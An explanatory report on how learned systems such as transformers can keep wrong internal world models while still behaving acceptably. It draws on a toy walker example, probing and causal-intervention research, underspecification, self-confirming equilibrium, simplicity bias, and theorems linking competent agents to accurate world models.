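# Wrong Internal Models Behind Acceptable Behaviour in Learned Systems

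## What counts as a wrong internal model

A learned system is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. Engineers choose its general form, and an automatic procedure adjusts its many numerical settings until its outputs on the examples are good. Language models, game-playing programs and route planners can all be learned systems. Since nobody writes down the rules that result, people who rely on such a system often want to know what it has learned about its subject, or domain, and whether that is correct.

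Good outputs do not show that a system's internal model of its domain is correct. A system can act acceptably for years with a wrong model if none of its inputs makes it rely on the part that is wrong. Similarly, a traveller whose map shows a bridge that does not exist will have no trouble while all his journeys stay on one bank of the river.

In this report, an *internal model* is a structure inside a system that represents parts of the domain and the relations between them, and that the system uses to produce its outputs. An internal model is *wrong* if something in it is false. Leaving out detail is not enough to make it wrong.

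### Training, prediction and state

Most of the research concerns neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple connected units. The numbers in a layer are the network's internal activity at that layer. During training, the training loss measures how far the network's outputs on the examples are from the desired ones, and the training procedure adjusts the network's settings in small steps to reduce it. The transformer, the design behind current large language models, is a neural network for sequences. It keeps a list of numbers for each item in the sequence, and at each layer an item's list can take in information from the items before it.

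Training for language transformers usually begins with next-token prediction, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes how the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the network's settings to improve the prediction. Tokens can also be moves in a game or turns at street corners.

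Which tokens can come next depends on the *state*, which is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In chess, the state is the arrangement of the pieces and a few other facts, such as whose turn it is. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In such a world, different histories that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations.

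### A walker on a line

As an example, a walker moves along a line of eleven positions, numbered 1 to 11. He starts at 6 and takes one step at a time, left or right. A left step is illegal at 1, and a right step is illegal at 11. A learned system receives the steps so far and gives the probability that a step in each direction is legal. A probability above one half counts as the answer "legal". After *l* steps left and *r* steps right, the walker is at position *p* = 6 − *l* + *r*. This position is the entire state.

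Suppose the training walks have at most four steps. There are thirty-one such walks, counting the empty one, and they reach only positions 2 to 10. After each one, the correct answer is that both steps are legal. At least four quite different internal mechanisms would produce that answer.

The system may have **no model**, only separate local rules, usually called *heuristics*: after two lefts, right is safe; after two lefts, a third left is safe; after a right, left is safe. Some of these rules hold on every walk (a right step can always undo a left one) and some only on short walks. No part of the system represents a position, and removing one rule leaves the others unchanged.

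A system with a coarse model may distinguish only "end" from "not end", treating positions 1 and 11 as one state and positions 2 to 10 as another. In this model, as on the line itself, both steps are legal at "not end", and a step from there mostly leads to "not end" again and occasionally to "end". At "end", one of the two steps is illegal.

A wrong model may contain all eleven places and the ten correct links between neighbours, plus an extra link between 1 and 11. The extra link turns the line into a ring, where every place has a neighbour on both sides, so a system with this model never classifies a step as illegal.

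The system may model the line correctly and track its current position, but occasionally slip by one place once a walk gets long.

| Inside the system | Any walk of up to four steps | Five lefts | A 61-step walk that ends at 1 | Fresh start at 1, with the system told so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habits | Correct | Wrong: left "legal" | Unpredictable | No steps for the habits to work on |
| Coarse | Correct | Wrong, but not fully confident | Wrong, but not fully confident | One direction illegal, no means of telling which |
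| Ring | Correct | Wrong and confident | Wrong and confident | Wrong and confident |
| Line, slipping count | Correct | Correct | Sometimes wrong | Correct |

Five lefts in a row and the 61-step walk are both *out of distribution* for this system, meaning unlike its training inputs. A failure on either is weak evidence for a ring, because a wrong answer after five lefts fits habits and a coarse model just as well, and a wrong answer after the long walk fits all four diagnoses. The fresh start at position 1 is more informative because it tests the map without requiring the system to count.

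Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that behaviour alone does not show which mechanism produced it. They study TaxiGPT, a set of transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. In one of these, they trace most illegal turns to errors about the current position on an accurate internal map. More than one diagnosis can also apply to a real system. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, cite a network trained on the board game Othello that represents the board internally but still relies on a variety of brittle heuristics to predict moves.

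### When a structure counts as the system's own model

Accuracy alone does not show that a system has a model, so the evidence has to come from inside the system. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game.

Researchers usually look for an internal model with a *linear probe*. They record the network's internal activity *z* on many inputs and fit a weighted sum of the numbers in *z* to recover some fact about the domain, such as the walker's position. If the formula works on fresh inputs, *z* contains the fact. But a successful probe might only show that *z* still contains the input, because a weighted sum of the raw input can sometimes recover the same fact. If each left step is written as −1 and each right step as +1, for example,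 the walker's position is 6 plus the sum of the steps. Li and colleagues therefore call a model "learned" only if no equally simple formula can recover it from the input, and "emergent" only if none can recover it from the output. Under this coding, the walker's position fails the input requirement but meets the output requirement, because the output "both steps legal" is the same at nine different positions.

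Philosophers of mind have worked on the same question for longer, and one family of answers sets two conditions. One of these, *structural correspondence*, requires a relation-preserving mapping *f* from items inside the system to things in the domain. This means that an internal relation *V* holds between items *a* and *b* exactly when a relation *H* holds in the domain between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*). In the walker's case, *V* is a link between two internal places and *H* is adjacency on the line.

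This condition is very easy to meet because, with enough freedom in choosing *V* and *f*, almost anything corresponds to almost anything else. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, adds that even a clear correspondence often plays no part in how a system uses its representations. Shea proposes the condition of *use*, under which a correspondence helps to fix what a structure represents only if the system exploits it. Williams applies both conditions to language models and divides use into two questions.

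One question is causal sensitivity, or whether later processing responds to the internal relation at all. Williams borrows an example from Shea. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and their shades might by chance mirror some relation in the world, but nothing in the brain reacts to a neuron's shade. Researchers test for causal sensitivity with *causal intervention*, in which they change the internal activity and observe whether the output changes as predicted. Williams discusses experiments in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick took the vector (the list of numbers) that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" inside a language model and added it while the model was processing other countries. With "China", the answer became "Beijing". The edit had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the mechanism is evidently more complicated than a single addition, but processing does respond to that relation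 at least some of the time. For the walker, the equivalent experiment is to cut the internal link between 6 and 5. If the system then stops labelling left as legal at 6, it has been using its map.

The other question, success relevance, is whether the system does well *because* the structure matches this part of the domain. Williams remarks that distances in a frog's neural activity might match the distances between asteroids in a far galaxy, but the match would not explain how the frog catches flies. The question is harder for language models. Their internal arrangement of colour words partly mirrors the arrangement of perceived colours, but perhaps only because people use words for similar colours in similar ways. The network would then be exploiting a pattern in text, and the match with perceived colour would be a by-product. To separate the two explanations, Williams suggests adjusting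 the internal arrangement towards the real-world structure or towards the textual one and seeing which change improves performance more.

What counts as good performance depends on training. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but most people have not yet heard. A network trained only to predict text still succeeds when it continues "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", because that is still the most likely continuation. If developers then train the network on human ratings of how helpful and honest its answers are, the same answer is a failure. So before calling an internal model wrong, one has to settle what it is a model of, since it can be accurate about what people write but mistaken about the places they write about.

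### What makes it false

A structure can represent the line without matching it completely, because correspondence comes in degrees. If a complete match were required, the ring would seem to be a correct model of a ring rather than a wrong model of the line. Ten of the ring's eleven links match the line. Those ten explain why the system succeeds on walks along the line, and they make the structure a model of the line. The remaining link represents a connection between positions 1 and 11 that the line lacks, and the system is disposed to act on it.

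Whether a model that leaves something out is wrong or only coarse depends on how the system treats what is missing. A street map without footpaths is coarse for a driver who knows that it leaves them out, but wrong for someone who reads every blank as "no way through". Likewise, the two-part model of the walker stays true only as long as it allows that a step from "not end" may lead to "end". Changing the rule to "from 'not end' one always stays at 'not end'" adds no detail but makes the model wrong.

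Some tests would miss the ring. Li and colleagues restrict their criteria to how a network represents the current state and leave the effects of actions for later work. A network with a ring inside is wrong about where a step from position 1 leads, but on any short walk it represents the walker at the correct position, so it can meet those criteria as well as a network with a line can.

### Whether a model that works can be wrong

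An instrumentalist, who judges models purely as tools, will find this fussy because every model distorts something. The ring and the line give the same answers after all thirty-one training walks, so calling the ring wrong means comparing it with a part of the world that the system never meets. The success condition gives this objection some support. If training success decides what a structure represents, the link between 1 and 11 may represent nothing, because it never contributed to any success.

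The ring system uses one operation to look up the neighbours of any position, and it handles the link between 1 and 11 just as it handles the link between 6 and 5. That link therefore shouldn't be considered in isolation, as it was in the last argument. Success in training established the operation, which covers the whole structure. If the walker is at position 1, the system will call left legal for the same reason it does at position 6.

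The main reply is that right and wrong models differ on *distinguishing cases*, which are inputs that would lead them to different outputs. Five lefts is such an input. States can be told apart in the same way. Vafa and colleagues build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages. It implies that if the description of the world has no redundant states, then for any two distinct states, at least one continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. Positions 5 and 8 on the line allow the same next steps, and only a continuation of four or more steps can tell them apart. For example, four rights are legal from 5 but illegal from 8.

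Continuations that separate two states can be very hard to find. Vafa and colleagues describe a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. For one pair of boards, the shortest continuation that separates them has four moves, yet about 8.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> continuations of twenty-nine moves fail to do so. A system could therefore confuse these two boards for many games before anyone noticed.

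The instrumentalist is right about one kind of case. If a system numbers the positions backwards, from 11 down to 1, and reads its own numbers accordingly, its outputs match those of the ordinary line on every possible walk, so it has made no error and only the labels differ. If the outputs would differ in some cases, but the system will never meet those cases, its model is wrong, though the error may be harmless. For example, someone may believe that a thermostat works like a tap, so that turning it up further heats the house faster, but this does no harm if nobody in the house is in a hurry to get warm.

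### Acceptable behaviour

Whether a system with a wrong model can still behave acceptably therefore depends on the requirements. Behaviour is acceptable relative to a *task*, which defines the correct outputs; a *range of inputs*, with some indication of how often each occurs; and a *tolerance* ε. The system's behaviour is acceptable if it gives incorrect outputs on at most a share ε of the inputs in the range.

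In the walker example, when the task is to name the legal steps and the range is walks of up to four steps, all four systems pass with a tolerance of zero. Extending the range to five steps gives sixty-three walks. The ring system fails on two of them, five lefts and five rights, so if each walk counts equally it is correct on 96.8 per cent. It passes with a tolerance of 5 per cent and fails with a tolerance of 1 per cent. Changing the task can matter more than changing the range or the tolerance. If the task is to say how many steps to the left the walker can take before he has to stop, the ring system has no correct answer even before he has moved.

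A strict tolerance gives little protection when most inputs in the range are easy. In the same Connect-4 variant, Vafa and colleagues consider a generator that picks one of the seven columns at random, regardless of earlier moves. It has no information about the board, yet on a grid a thousand rows high it proposes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of all states.

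## Why training can leave a wrong model uncorrected

Training adjusts a system only in response to its loss on the training inputs. A wrong model can remain because it adds almost nothing to that loss, or because the training procedure never reaches the better model. This can happen in several ways, most of which leave a trace that someone examining the system can look for.

### The error hardly changes the loss

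In the Connect-4 variant, the state is the number of disks in each of the seven columns. If each column can hold up to 1,000 disks, each number runs from 0 to 1,000, so there are 1,001<sup>7</sup> combinations. No column is full in (1,000/1,001)<sup>7</sup> of them, or 99.3 per cent, and in those states a generator that picks columns at random always makes a legal move. This accounts for Vafa and colleagues' figure of more than 99 per cent.

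That figure counts all states equally, but some states occur more often than others in real games. If both players always choose at random among the columns that still have room, the columns fill up at about the same time, and at least one is full during roughly the last 300 of the 7,000 moves. Over such a game, about 98.5 per cent of the generator's moves are legal.

The training loss also differs little between the random generator and a predictor that tracks the board perfectly. In next-token prediction, the loss on one token is usually −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the system gave to the token that came next. The random generator gives every column a probability of 1/7, so its loss is always ln 7, or about 1.946. The perfect tracker does no better while every column has room. Once a column is full, it can divide the probability among the others, which lowers its loss by about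 0.54 per move on average. But only 4.3 per cent of moves are made after a column has filled, so the average reduction over the whole game is 0.043 × 0.54, or about 0.023 per move. Having no information about the board therefore raises the average loss by a little over 1 per cent.

If an error matters on a share *f* of the training inputs and adds *L* to the loss on each of them, it adds *f* × *L* to the average loss. An error that matters once in 10,000 inputs and adds 5 each time raises the average by 0.0005, which is easy to miss among the ordinary fluctuations of training. *L* also measures only training loss, not the harm an error would do in use, so a route planner may incur the same loss for a turn into a river as for a turn into a cul-de-sac.

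Even when *f* is small, training may well remove the error if there is enough data. An error that matters in one of every 10,000 inputs matters 100,000 times in a billion training inputs. But if *f* is exactly zero, more data of the same kind cannot correct the error. For example, *f* is zero for the false link between positions 1 and 11 in the walker's ring as long as no training walk has more than four steps.

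One can check whether a system is at risk by comparing its score with that of a predictor that has no information about the state. If the two scores are close, the system's score is weak evidence of a correct model. One can also compute the score separately on the inputs where the suspected error would matter. In the last 300 moves of the Connect-4 game, more than a third of the random generator's moves are illegal.

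When *f* × *L* is small, systems with different internal models can finish training with almost the same loss. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a trained system, *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training domain. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed (the number that fixes the network's initial settings), may then determine which predictor it returns.

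D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data favour a bad solution. One system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks improved its predictions in training, so a system that ignored them would have scored worse. In an underspecified pipeline, a sound predictor would score as well as the flawed one, but nothing in training favours it.

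One test for underspecification is to retrain a system with different random seeds and give each copy *stress tests*, which are inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (2020) reports copies that matched on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests in vision, medical imaging, language and health-record prediction. Such differences show that training did not determine the behaviour being tested. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the copies share a design and a training objective and may all make the same mistake.

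### Nothing in training connects the facts

A network can also fit every fact in its training data without learning how the facts are related. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds to study this. Each world has numbered states and a few actions, and each action leads from any state to exactly one next state. A fact such as "action L leads from state 2 to state 1" is called a *transition*.

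Each world also obeys a *constraint*, a rule that two different sequences of actions have the same effect from every state. In an inverse world, L followed by R leads back to the start. In a commutative world, the order of two actions makes no difference. In a composition world, one action has the same effect as two others in a row, just as "grandparent" means the parent of a parent. In a periodic world, repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start.

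The standard worlds had 1,024 states. Detkov and Thomson chose the actions at random, subject to the constraint. They trained networks on paths through 95 per cent of the transitions and tested them on the remaining 5 per cent, which they picked so that the constraint and the training data together determined each one. For example, if L leads from 2 to 1 and the two actions are inverses, R must lead from 1 to 2.

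The networks were trained on the same paths in two ways. In *next-state training*, the input shows the state after every action, and the network predicts the next state. In *compositional training*, the input gives only the starting state and the actions, so the network has to work out the states in between. Most experiments used paths of two actions.

With next-state training, transformers and other sequence networks learned the training transitions but did no better than chance on the held-out ones in inverse, commutative, composition and periodic worlds. Scaling did not help. In inverse worlds of up to 8,192 states, transformers with up to 10 million parameters (adjustable settings) got every training transition right but at most 0.4 per cent of the held-out ones. Next-state training succeeded only in a trivial world where two actions always had the same effect.

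Training probably leaves the wrong model uncorrected because a table with one entry per state and action is enough for a perfect training score. The entry for R at state 1 can be wrong without affecting the entry for L at state 2. The training data contain the evidence for the right answer, but the loss is the same whether or not the network uses it.

Compositional training, which hides the intermediate states, greatly improved accuracy on held-out transitions, to an average of about 96 per cent in inverse, commutative and composition worlds. In the inverse world, transformers had learned all the training transitions by step 1,200 but needed about 16,000 steps to get half of the held-out ones right. An engineer who stopped training once the training score was perfect would have missed this improvement.

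In 64 per cent of the errors under next-state training, the network predicted the state that a *different* action leads to from the same place. These errors may reflect the lack of a model rather than a wrong model in which the two actions are the same. On the training transitions, the same networks distinguished the two actions at almost every state, and a lookup table that filled each missing entry with a neighbouring one would produce the same errors.

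Compositional training has limits too. It failed completely in periodic worlds, even when the training paths were long enough to contain a full loop. It also did much worse on transitions that need more than one step of inference. Suppose that in a commutative world F leads from 1 to 0, R leads from 0 to 2, and R leads from 1 to 3. Since the order of F and R makes no difference, F must lead from 3 to 2. Inferring this takes one step if all three premises are in the training data, and more if the network has to infer one of them first. After training on paths of two actions, accuracy was 95 per cent for transitions that need one step, 49 per cent for two, 15 per cent for three and 5 per cent for four. Training on paths of four actions raised accuracy on two-step transitions to 95 per cent, but accuracy on the transitions that need the most steps levelled off at roughly 20 per cent.

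Detkov and Thomson found a similar contrast outside these worlds. They further trained existing language models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts about 512 renamed people. When the sentences named everyone in the chain ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera"), the models scored about 1 per cent on held-out inverse and grandparent relations. When the sentences left out the person in the middle, the models scored 45 per cent on inverse relations and 73 per cent on grandparents. The grandparent score overstates what the models learned, because the training sentences included "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which nearly states the answer. Removing such paths from an artificial composition world lowered accuracy from 92 to 50 per cent. Neither phrasing taught the models to infer "child" from "parent", where one person can have several children.

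The constraint that L and R are always inverses does not appear in the training data. A world in which they are inverses everywhere except at one held-out state fits the data just as well, so the constraint cannot be deduced from the data alone. This helps to explain why the error persists. The networks' answers are still wrong for someone who relies on the system in a world where the constraint holds.

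A stronger reservation is that the actions were random, so the networks had no other regularity to use. Real domains have more structure, and results there may be less extreme. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports an intermediate result for chains of two operations on binary numbers. Accuracy was 88 to 94 per cent on the training chains but 28 to 73 per cent on four held-out chains. The hardest of the four began with an operation that drops the last digit. Several numbers then give the same result, so the other chains provide less information about the held-out one.

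Training is more likely to leave a wrong model uncorrected when the input gives the state at every step and each target can be produced from a single fact. Turn-by-turn directions are less risky in this respect because they list turns but not the street corners in between, so TaxiGPT has to combine the turns to keep track of its position. A quick check for a system at risk is to ask it for the reverse of facts in its training data, or for what follows from two of them together.

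### The system's own choices keep the evidence away

A system that learns from the results of its own actions may never take an action it underrates, and so never find out that its estimate was wrong. Economists have studied the same problem in people and firms. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes a situation in which every player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and these beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. A player's beliefs about what would happen if they acted differently may be false, but nothing the player observes contradicts them.

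The problem can arise with a single decision-maker and two options. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example in which an old option always pays 0, while a new one pays +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Suppose the new option succeeds three times in four, and so pays +0.5 on average, but the decision-maker believes that it succeeds one time in four and pays −0.5. He chooses the old option and receives 0, as he expected. He can keep choosing it forever, missing out on an average of 0.5 per round without knowing it.

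A patient decision-maker might try the new option anyway, since a good result would benefit him in all later rounds. Fudenberg and Levine express patience as a discount factor δ, meaning that a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now. They used simulations to estimate the share of rounds in which the decision-maker uses the option that is actually better, giving later rounds less weight.

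| Believed average payoff of the new option | True average payoff | Time on the better option, δ = 0.5 | Time on the better option, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +0.2 | 0% | 50.6% |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| +0.2 | −0.2 | 10.2% | 39.2% |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 6.1% | 47.5% |

A decision-maker who overrates an option corrects his mistake when he tries it and sees it fail, but one who underrates it may never try it. With δ = 0.9, the best policy is to give up on the new option once failures outnumber successes by two. In the second row, the decision-maker's initial belief counts as one past success and three past failures, so he never tries the new option. In the first row, his belief counts as two successes and three failures, so he tries it, but he gives up for good if the first trial fails, which happens 40 per cent of the time.

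Occasional evidence can also mislead. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. Now and then one refuses and gets nothing, because the investor puts all his money into the other. An analyst would conclude that refusing is a disaster. But if both countries refused, the investor would still invest in both, and each would be better off than with a monopoly. The analyst couldn't learn this from the records, which contain many refusals by one country at a time but none by both at once.

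Reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its actions to earn more reward, has the same weakness. Fudenberg and Levine note that learners which track only the reward of each action can behave very similarly, even though they have no explicit beliefs. A simple learner of this kind keeps an estimate *Q* for each action. After an action earns a reward *r*, the learner replaces that action's *Q* with *Q* + η(*r* − *Q*), where η is a small number, and leaves the other estimates unchanged. If the estimates start at 0 for the old option and −0.5 for the new one, and the system always takes the action with the highest estimate, the −0.5 never changes.

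The usual remedy is exploration, where the system occasionally acts at random. If it does so in a tenth of the rounds and has two actions, it takes the less favoured one in 5 per cent of rounds, which is plenty to correct this error. Other errors show only after several unusual actions in a row. The probability of five in a row is 0.05<sup>5</sup>, or about one in three million, so *f* is again tiny. Fudenberg and Levine mention a related result for people, that false beliefs about play two or more steps away from the usual course can persist even among very patient players.

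A low estimate for an untried action may be only a number attached to that action, so it isn't necessarily a wrong internal model. But some systems also learn how their actions change the state and use this to plan, and they too lack evidence about actions they haven't tried.

Records of a system's past actions show where its model could be wrong without being corrected. If the system has rarely taken an action in a certain kind of situation, its predictions about that action there are largely untested. For example, a lender's system that rejects a whole group of applicants gets no data on whether they would have repaid, though its record on the loans it does grant can still be excellent.

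### An easy solution comes first

Even where the data favour the better model, a network may learn a simpler one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes *simplicity bias* as the tendency of learning algorithms to find solutions that encode simple functions. This bias often helps, because simple rules tend to hold on new data, but it does harm when a simple cue happens to work in training. For example, a network that sorts photographs of birds into water birds and land birds can classify many of them correctly by detecting water in the background.

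One proposed cause is *gradient starvation*, a term introduced in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The gradient determines how training adjusts the network. In a task with two classes, let *m* measure how strongly the output favours the correct one. The usual loss is ln(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>), and the adjustment that an example produces is proportional to 1/(1 + e<sup>*m*</sup>). When the output favours neither class, *m* is 0 and this factor is 0.5. Once an easy cue has raised *m* to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The examples then do little to train the network on any subtler cue they contain.

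The 2018 paper illustrates this with pictures of cats and dogs in which light intensity also helped distinguish the two animals. The pictures still showed whiskers and body shapes, but the network did not learn to use them. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When a slight shift of the points let a straight line barely separate the groups, the network relied on horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Neither longer training nor several standard adjustments to the method changed this. The same paper proves, for a simplified network with two interacting cues, that strengthening the stronger cue reduces the network's response to the weaker one.

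More data can sometimes overcome the bias. Marty and colleagues treat learning as a problem of describing the training data in as few bits as possible. A solution costs *C* bits to describe, plus extra bits to make up for its imperfect predictions, which come to *D* per example when averaged over all the training examples. A complex solution *c* becomes cheaper than a shortcut *s* once the number of examples *N* satisfies

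*N* > (*C<sub>c</sub>* − *C<sub>s</sub>*) / (*D<sub>s</sub>* − *D<sub>c</sub>*).

Suppose the complex solution takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but makes no errors, while the shortcut fails on 1 per cent of examples and each failure adds 10 bits. The difference in *D* is then *f* × *L* = 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 bits per example, so the complex solution makes up for its extra length after 10,000 examples. If the shortcut fails on only one example in 10,000, this takes a million examples, and if it never fails in training, no amount of data is enough.

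Marty and colleagues tested this on a small image task in which networks judged whether a handwritten digit was above or below five, and the digit's colour also partly predicted the answer. The formula predicted quite accurately the amount of data at which the networks would switch from one cue to another (correlation 0.976). But more data did not always help. In a version with faint watermarks showing where each image came from, networks with enough data switched from using the digit's shape to using the watermarks, which predicted the answer better in training but would be useless on images from elsewhere.

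It is less clear how far this holds in large models. Language models do seem to learn simple statistics first. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, cites findings that their early predictions follow overall word frequency and that a component for predicting each word from the previous one forms early. It also raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that these happen to be simple. In that case, a wrong model would persist because the inputs that expose it are rare, not because the right model is complex.

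Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, looked for gradient starvation inside transformers. A transformer gives each earlier item in the sequence an attention weight that sets how much it draws on that item. The weights sum to one, and the gradient that would raise an item's weight is proportional to the weight the item already has. So if nearly all the attention in a program is on punctuation, the network is slow to learn to attend to the line that defines a variable. When Zhao and Du blocked the gradients from punctuation and similar tokens in a small transformer trained on artificial code, the network learned the links between variables sooner.

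They then examined saved training stages of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. At first its gradients hardly pointed towards the right links. This alignment rose briefly and unstably around step 5,000, then grew steadily from step 20,000 onwards. So starvation, if that was the cause, delayed the better solution but did not prevent it. This may be because a language model's loss never gets close to zero, so there is always some pressure left to improve.

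For larger models, the evidence is indirect. Zhao and Du fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to fill in missing variable names in Python code. Accuracy rose from 33.5 to 34.3 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 36.2 per cent when they added a training signal that rewarded attention to the right definition. The original training had evidently left something to learn, but the added signal might have helped whether or not starvation was the cause. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that language models can lower their loss by recognising a familiar phrase while deeper features remain unlearned, and recommends showing them difficult examples more often. For large image models, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) says that the role of simplicity bias at larger scale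 is underexplored and that existing measures can confuse a complex model with a simple one that has large outputs. The evidence that large models learn simple solutions first is therefore stronger than the evidence that these solutions permanently block better ones.

The risk is greatest when the training loss falls close to zero early and an easy cue could explain why. To check for this, Marty and colleagues shuffle one cue among the test inputs, so that it no longer predicts the right answer, and measure how much accuracy drops. A large drop shows that the system depends on that cue.

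### Errors that cancel

Two errors can also cancel each other out. Suppose a system's output depends on two internal quantities, *u* and *v*, only through their sum. If *u* is too high by some amount and *v* is too low by the same amount, every output is correct and the loss provides no signal to correct either. Correcting *u* alone would make the outputs wrong. Such a pair of errors could therefore survive training, though this example doesn't show that they are common. One possible sign is that a repair makes part of the model more accurate but the system's outputs worse. The errors may also affect the outputs when a new task uses *u* without *v*.

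## How accurate a competent system's model has to be

An error in a system's model can survive training if it rarely affects performance. An error is more likely to affect performance when the system has to do well at many different tasks, so one might expect broad competence to rule out a badly wrong model. Several theorems support this expectation, while other work shows that a system can plan perfectly with a false model. The results are compatible because they assume different ranges of goals.

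### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem that people usually summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system's outcome steady, as a thermostat does for a room's temperature.

The theorem proves much less than this. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. This policy is what the theorem calls a model. Suppose a machine has a reset button that returns it to zero from any state, and the regulator's job is to keep it at zero. A regulator that always presses the button does this perfectly, but its policy contains almost no information about how the machine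 behaves. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) cites criticism of the theorem's proof and of its loose definitions of "model" and "goodness".

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a more careful version, in which an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. The observer may interpret these beliefs as describing the true environment, but a simpler model may fit the same behaviour. Good regulation alone therefore doesn't show that a regulator's model is accurate.

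### Coping with changes to the environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a stronger result. It considers an agent that observes some variables and makes one decision, which earns a payoff. The variables influence one another and the payoff, but the decision does not influence the variables. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at one value or shifting it by a constant amount. The agent is told what has changed but gets no new training. Its *regret* is the average payoff it loses compared with the best possible policy for the changed environment.

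If the agent has no regret after any such change, its decisions almost always determine the correct causal model of everything that influences the payoff: which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. If its regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate model, in which the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the regret and weak causal links may be missing.

For example, suppose a doctor has to decide which patients to treat for an infection. Past records show that fever and infection tend to occur together, which would be true whichever causes the other. The doctor then moves to a ward where every patient has taken a drug that lowers fever. If infection causes fever, a normal temperature is no longer a sign of health, but if fever causes infection, the drug will have prevented some infections. The doctor must be right about which causes which to keep making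 good decisions.

In the proof, Richens and Everitt apply different changes at random in varying proportions and find the proportions at which the agent's decision switches. These proportions depend on the probabilities in the environment, so they can be used to infer those probabilities.

Even this theorem does not cover features that leave the average payoff unchanged. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a variable *X* affects only how widely another variable *Y* varies around zero, and the payoff is the decision plus *Y*. An agent could be completely wrong about *X* without any regret. The words "almost always" exclude finely balanced cases like this one. The theorem also requires low regret after changes to every relevant variable, including those the agent cannot observe, which would be hard to establish for a real system.

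### Pursuing many goals

Richens and Everitt's agent makes a single decision that doesn't change the environment, whereas Richens and colleagues study agents whose actions change its state. In the latter paper, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes the current one. Every state can be reached from every other, and the agent has at least two actions. The probability *P* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s'* never changes.

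A goal may require the agent to reach a certain state immediately, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of such sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent satisfies

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible agent's probability of success.

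Here δ is a maximum failure rate that bounds the agent's regret. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

Under these assumptions, a tester can recover *P* from the agent's choices alone. The agent has to take action *a* in state *s* a total of *N* times, and it can choose between two goals. It can either begin with a certain first action and then arrive in *s'* at most *k* times, or begin with a different first action and then arrive in *s'* more than *k* times. The first action therefore shows which goal the agent has chosen. The tester repeats the test with increasing values of *k* until the choice switches.

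Suppose *P* is 0.3 and *N* is 10. The probability of arriving in *s'* at most twice is 38 per cent, and the probability of arriving at most three times is 65 per cent. The best possible agent therefore chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 2 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 3. Dividing the switching point by *N* gives the correct estimate, 3/10. An agent with δ = 0.4 might switch at 2 instead, because its 38 per cent chance of success is still more than 0.6 times the 62 per cent chance from the better choice. The estimate would then be 0.2.

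In general, the estimate *P̂* satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The first action is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two more, so *N* attempts require a depth of *n* = 2*N* + 1. With fifty attempts (*n* = 101), *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. Even an agent that fails often must act on accurate probabilities if its goals are long enough. With *P* still at 0.5, δ = 0.9 and a depth of 10,001, the error is at most about 0.022.

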